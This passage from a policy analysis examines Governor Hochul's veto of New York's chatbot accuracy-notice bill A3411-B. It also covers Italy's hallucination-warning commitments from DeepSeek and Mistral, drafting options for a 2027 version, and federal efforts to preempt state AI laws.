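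The companies could word their warnings differently. Mistral's website warns that its chatbot may make errors and tells users to check its responses, while its phone app has room only for a shorter line about possible errors. PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026) reports that Mistral had one day to change its website and a week to change its app. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out all its commitments, the same period that A3411-B allowed. A company that breaks its commitments risks a fine of between €10,000 and €10 million.

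Italy did this under ordinary consumer law, without a special law on AI notices. The authority reasoned that choosing a chatbot is a commercial decision even if the chatbot is free, so a company can treat consumers unfairly by hiding the risk of error. Judge Bernal reasoned similarly in California when he found that summaries of training data help people choose which model to trust.

In a dispute with Italy's communications regulator, which compared chatbots to search engines, the authority pointed out that chatbots also write poetry and computer code. It still accepted one permanent notice for every use, which is some evidence that a general notice is workable on a general-purpose chatbot. This evidence doesn't answer Hochul's concern about tools that make only art, because none of the three products was such a tool and the Italian authority did not have to apply the First Amendment.

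DeepSeek also promised to invest in reducing hallucinations, which A3411-B would not have required of anyone. The company must report that it has taken the measures, but the promise is hard to check because, as PPC Land notes, it does not have to show that its error rate fell.

New York Attorney General Letitia James could seek similar notices without Hochul's signature, under the state's existing law against deceptive business practices. In 2024 she asked Meta what it told users about accuracy. She would need to argue that a company deceives people by saying nothing about errors. Any settlement would bind only the company that signed it, but only a few large chatbots still lack a notice.

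### Why Hochul signed the other laws

Hochul said she vetoed the bill because of its reach, its effect on art and fiction, and the constitutional risk. She has not objected to notices in general. When the advertising law took effect in June 2026, she praised "simple, honest disclosure" in her office's *Governor Hochul Announces First-in-the-nation Law Requiring Disclosure*. When she signed the social media warning law, she compared its labels to those on tobacco and on some sugary and salty foods, according to The New York Sun's *New York Implements ‘Black Box’ Warnings for Social Media Platforms*.

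Her explanation fits the pricing and advertising laws. A shop can tell whether it used personal data to set a price, and an advertiser can tell whether it knowingly used a synthetic actor. Neither has to put a notice on work where it is irrelevant. The explanation fits the social media law less well, because that law makes platforms interrupt many adults with a warning that raises harder constitutional questions than an accuracy notice would. The most likely reason she treated that law differently is that it is meant to protect young people's mental health.

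Jon Campbell, the reporter who covers the governor, told WAMC that she had moved from championing AI toward being skeptical of it, especially in the last months of her reelection campaign. He connected her ban on chatbot toys to her image as the state's first "mom governor". His account helps explain why she favors child-safety bills, but the only reasons he gave for the veto were the ones she had stated herself.

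Loose drafting probably does not explain the veto either. The advertising law has several of the same gaps, and in October 2026 Hochul signed a law banning about a dozen kinds of "unsafe" behavior by companion chatbots toward children, including flattery and claims to have emotions. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, said in an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News that several of the categories were broad or undefined. The attorney general can seek to have a chatbot shut down for violating that law, a much harsher consequence than a fine for a missing notice.

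How each measure reached the governor may matter more. The pricing notice was part of the state budget, according to Kelley Drye's *New York’s Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Law Takes Effect*, and so was the companion law. In New York the governor submits the budget bills and negotiates the final text with legislative leaders before they vote, so Hochul could settle her objections to those two measures in advance, but the wording of A3411-B was already fixed when it reached her.

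The advertising law did not go through the budget, but the actors' union SAG-AFTRA publicly supported it, and its exemption for expressive works removed an obvious reason for film studios to oppose it. The accuracy bill had neither advantage. This comparison is an inference from the record, since Hochul has not compared the bills publicly.

### What a new version could change

The simplest change would be to cover only chatbots that the public uses. Colorado's definition, a publicly accessible service that mainly simulates conversation, would exclude employers' internal tools and most image generators. It would also exclude many of the cases the state might lose in court, such as the film studio drawing a sea monster. But other products that make errors would not need a notice. AI summaries in search results would probably fall outside the definition, even though several of the defamation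 suits against Google concern false statements in its search products.

Under a narrower scope, someone who asks ChatGPT for a ghost story would still see the notice. Legislators could add an exception for creative uses, but they would have to decide whether it applied to whole products or to individual answers. An exception for products designed mainly for art or fiction would be easy to apply and would spare a cartoon generator a pointless notice, but it would also exempt that generator when someone uses it to fake a news photograph. Companies might also start describing their chatbots as entertainment. An exception for individual answers would be more precise, but the software would have to infer whether each user wanted facts, and a historical novelist may want both fact and invention in one paragraph.

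Better wording could avoid much of this problem. The notice could read, "This chatbot can state false things as fact. Check important information." The first sentence is true of a general-purpose chatbot even while it is writing a ghost story, because it describes what the system can do and does not suggest that the story is inaccurate. This wording would also be easier to defend as purely factual, though Hochul might still object that people who want fiction have to see it.

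The state could make such a sentence a safe harbor, so that any company displaying it in a specified size and place would automatically comply. Other companies could write their own notices but would risk a court finding them not conspicuous enough. This would address the complaint that "clearly and conspicuously" is vague without requiring every company to use the state's words, as the pricing law does. But most companies would use only the approved sentence. Experiments suggest that warnings about particular weaknesses can work better than general ones, and a company would have little reason to write one if doing so meant losing legal certainty. The law could reduce this problem by protecting any notice that contains the approved sentence, whatever else it adds.

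Voice assistants need a different form of notice. Legislators could let companies give it aloud once a day, as the companion law does, though a listener might forget a spoken notice by the afternoon, while a written one stays on the screen. The advertising law exempts audio ads entirely. A similar exemption for voice assistants would be simpler, but people who use a chatbot only by voice, including some who cannot read a screen, would get no notice.

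The penalty is the easiest part to fix. A daily limit like the companion law's would remove the risk of a billion-dollar maximum, but it would also deter the largest companies less, especially if legislators went back to the much lower cap in the January 2025 text.

Legislators could also give companies time to correct mistakes. The pricing law requires a warning letter before any penalty, but this lets a business put off complying until the attorney general notices. Colorado's new law on automated decisions is a better model. Companies generally get 60 days to correct a violation if the attorney general thinks it can be corrected, but the attorney general can refuse this to those that break the law knowingly or repeatedly. The right to correct violations expires in 2030, by which time companies should know the rules.

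Another option is to follow DeepSeek's commitments and require a notice only on answers about subjects such as medicine, law and money. This would respond to the Business Council's request for a threshold based on risk, and people might take an occasional warning more seriously than a permanent one. But it would not have covered Meta's false harassment stories, even though the bill began with them. The software would also miss some risky questions, and users could wrongly assume that answers without a warning were reliable.

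Vanel once expected regulations to settle the details, but none of these changes would supply them. Hochul is creating an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust, which will first oversee the largest AI developers. A new bill could authorize that office to approve notices for cars, watches and other unusual devices. Legislators would give up some control over the notices, but they would not have to amend the law for each new kind of product.

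### Vanel's plan for 2027

After the veto, Vanel told WXXI News that he hoped he and the governor agreed that "some sort of disclosure is important", and that he could talk to her if they disagreed only about how to do it. Hochul has not publicly promised to support a new version, but her veto message did not reject accuracy notices for chatbots that people use for facts, so there is room for a deal.

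Hochul told reporters after signing the toy ban that she would say more about AI in her State of the State address in January 2027. That speech opens the budget season, and the budget may be the best place for a compromise. Vanel and Gonzalez could agree with her on the exceptions before a vote, as legislators did with the companion law. But the sponsors would have less control over the text.

Sponsors of the health-privacy bill that Hochul vetoed in 2025 rewrote it. The original would have covered companies handling the health data of anyone physically in New York, and made them wait at least 24 hours before asking a customer for consent. In February 2026, Senator Liz Krueger and Assemblymember Linda Rosenthal filed a version without language that business groups had long opposed, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Democrats Push New Health Data Privacy Bill After Hochul Veto* (2026).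 The new bill focused on people seeking abortions and gender-affirming care. Vanel and Gonzalez could also focus their bill on the people a false answer could harm most, but they would have to decide how much of the public to leave out.

### Federal pressure on state AI laws

Any new version would also have to contend with the federal government's campaign against state AI laws. On 11 December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold part of a federal broadband subsidy from states whose AI laws the Commerce Department considered onerous.

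The order told the Commerce Department to identify laws that make AI models change truthful outputs, and laws that may unconstitutionally compel companies to disclose information. An accuracy notice doesn't change outputs, so only the disclosure part could apply. The order therefore raises much the same First Amendment question as Hochul's veto, and a version of the bill that is safer in court would also be harder for the federal government to target.

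Two other parts of the order could matter more. The order directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. It also called for draft legislation to override state AI laws, with exceptions for child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI, but none specifically for consumer notices. Hochul's laws on companion chatbots for children and on AI toys fit the child-safety exception much better than an accuracy notice for everyone would.

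An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law. Congress can, as Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026) explains, but attempts to attach a ban on state AI laws to two major bills failed in 2025. Federal agencies can override state law only within the authority Congress has given them. By May 2026, the Commerce Department's list and the FCC's proceeding had both stalled, according to The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

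In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement on companies that suppress accurate AI outputs. The FTC argued that federal law may override even Colorado's lighter replacement law, because the risk of liability could push developers to alter what their models produce. This argument would fit an accuracy notice poorly. The law firm BCLP observes in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* that the proposal itself emphasizes disclosure to consumers. The privacy group EPIC told the FTC that it had no authority to override state law. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

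Federal pressure can affect state laws without a court victory. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's original AI law in April 2026, and the state replaced the law the next month, before any judge had ruled on it. Colorado also had its own reasons, since its governor had called the original law too complex when he signed it. On 5 November the department announced a larger Super Intelligence Task Force, which will take over the work of the earlier AI task force and coordinate civil lawsuits, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

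WXXI News' *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York’s AI bill* reported that, while negotiating the RAISE Act in December 2025, Hochul acknowledged that the executive order was now part of her decision-making. She also said it would be "devastating" if Washington took away states' power to protect their residents. She still signed the synthetic performer law the same week, and she did not give the order as a reason for vetoing A3411-B.

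Congress could still change the legal position in 2027, when Democrats take over the House. The leading proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would preserve state rules for companies that deploy AI, and that one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, now wants to let states keep rules stricter than the federal ones. An accuracy notice would probably survive as a rule for deployers. But OpenAI and Google also develop the models they offer to the public, so they could argue that the notice is a risk transparency duty on developers. A3411-B would have been open to that argument because it placed the duty on the "owner, licensee or operator" of a system. Vanel and Gonzalez could weaken the argument by placing the duty only on whoever operates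 the chatbot, as the companion law does.
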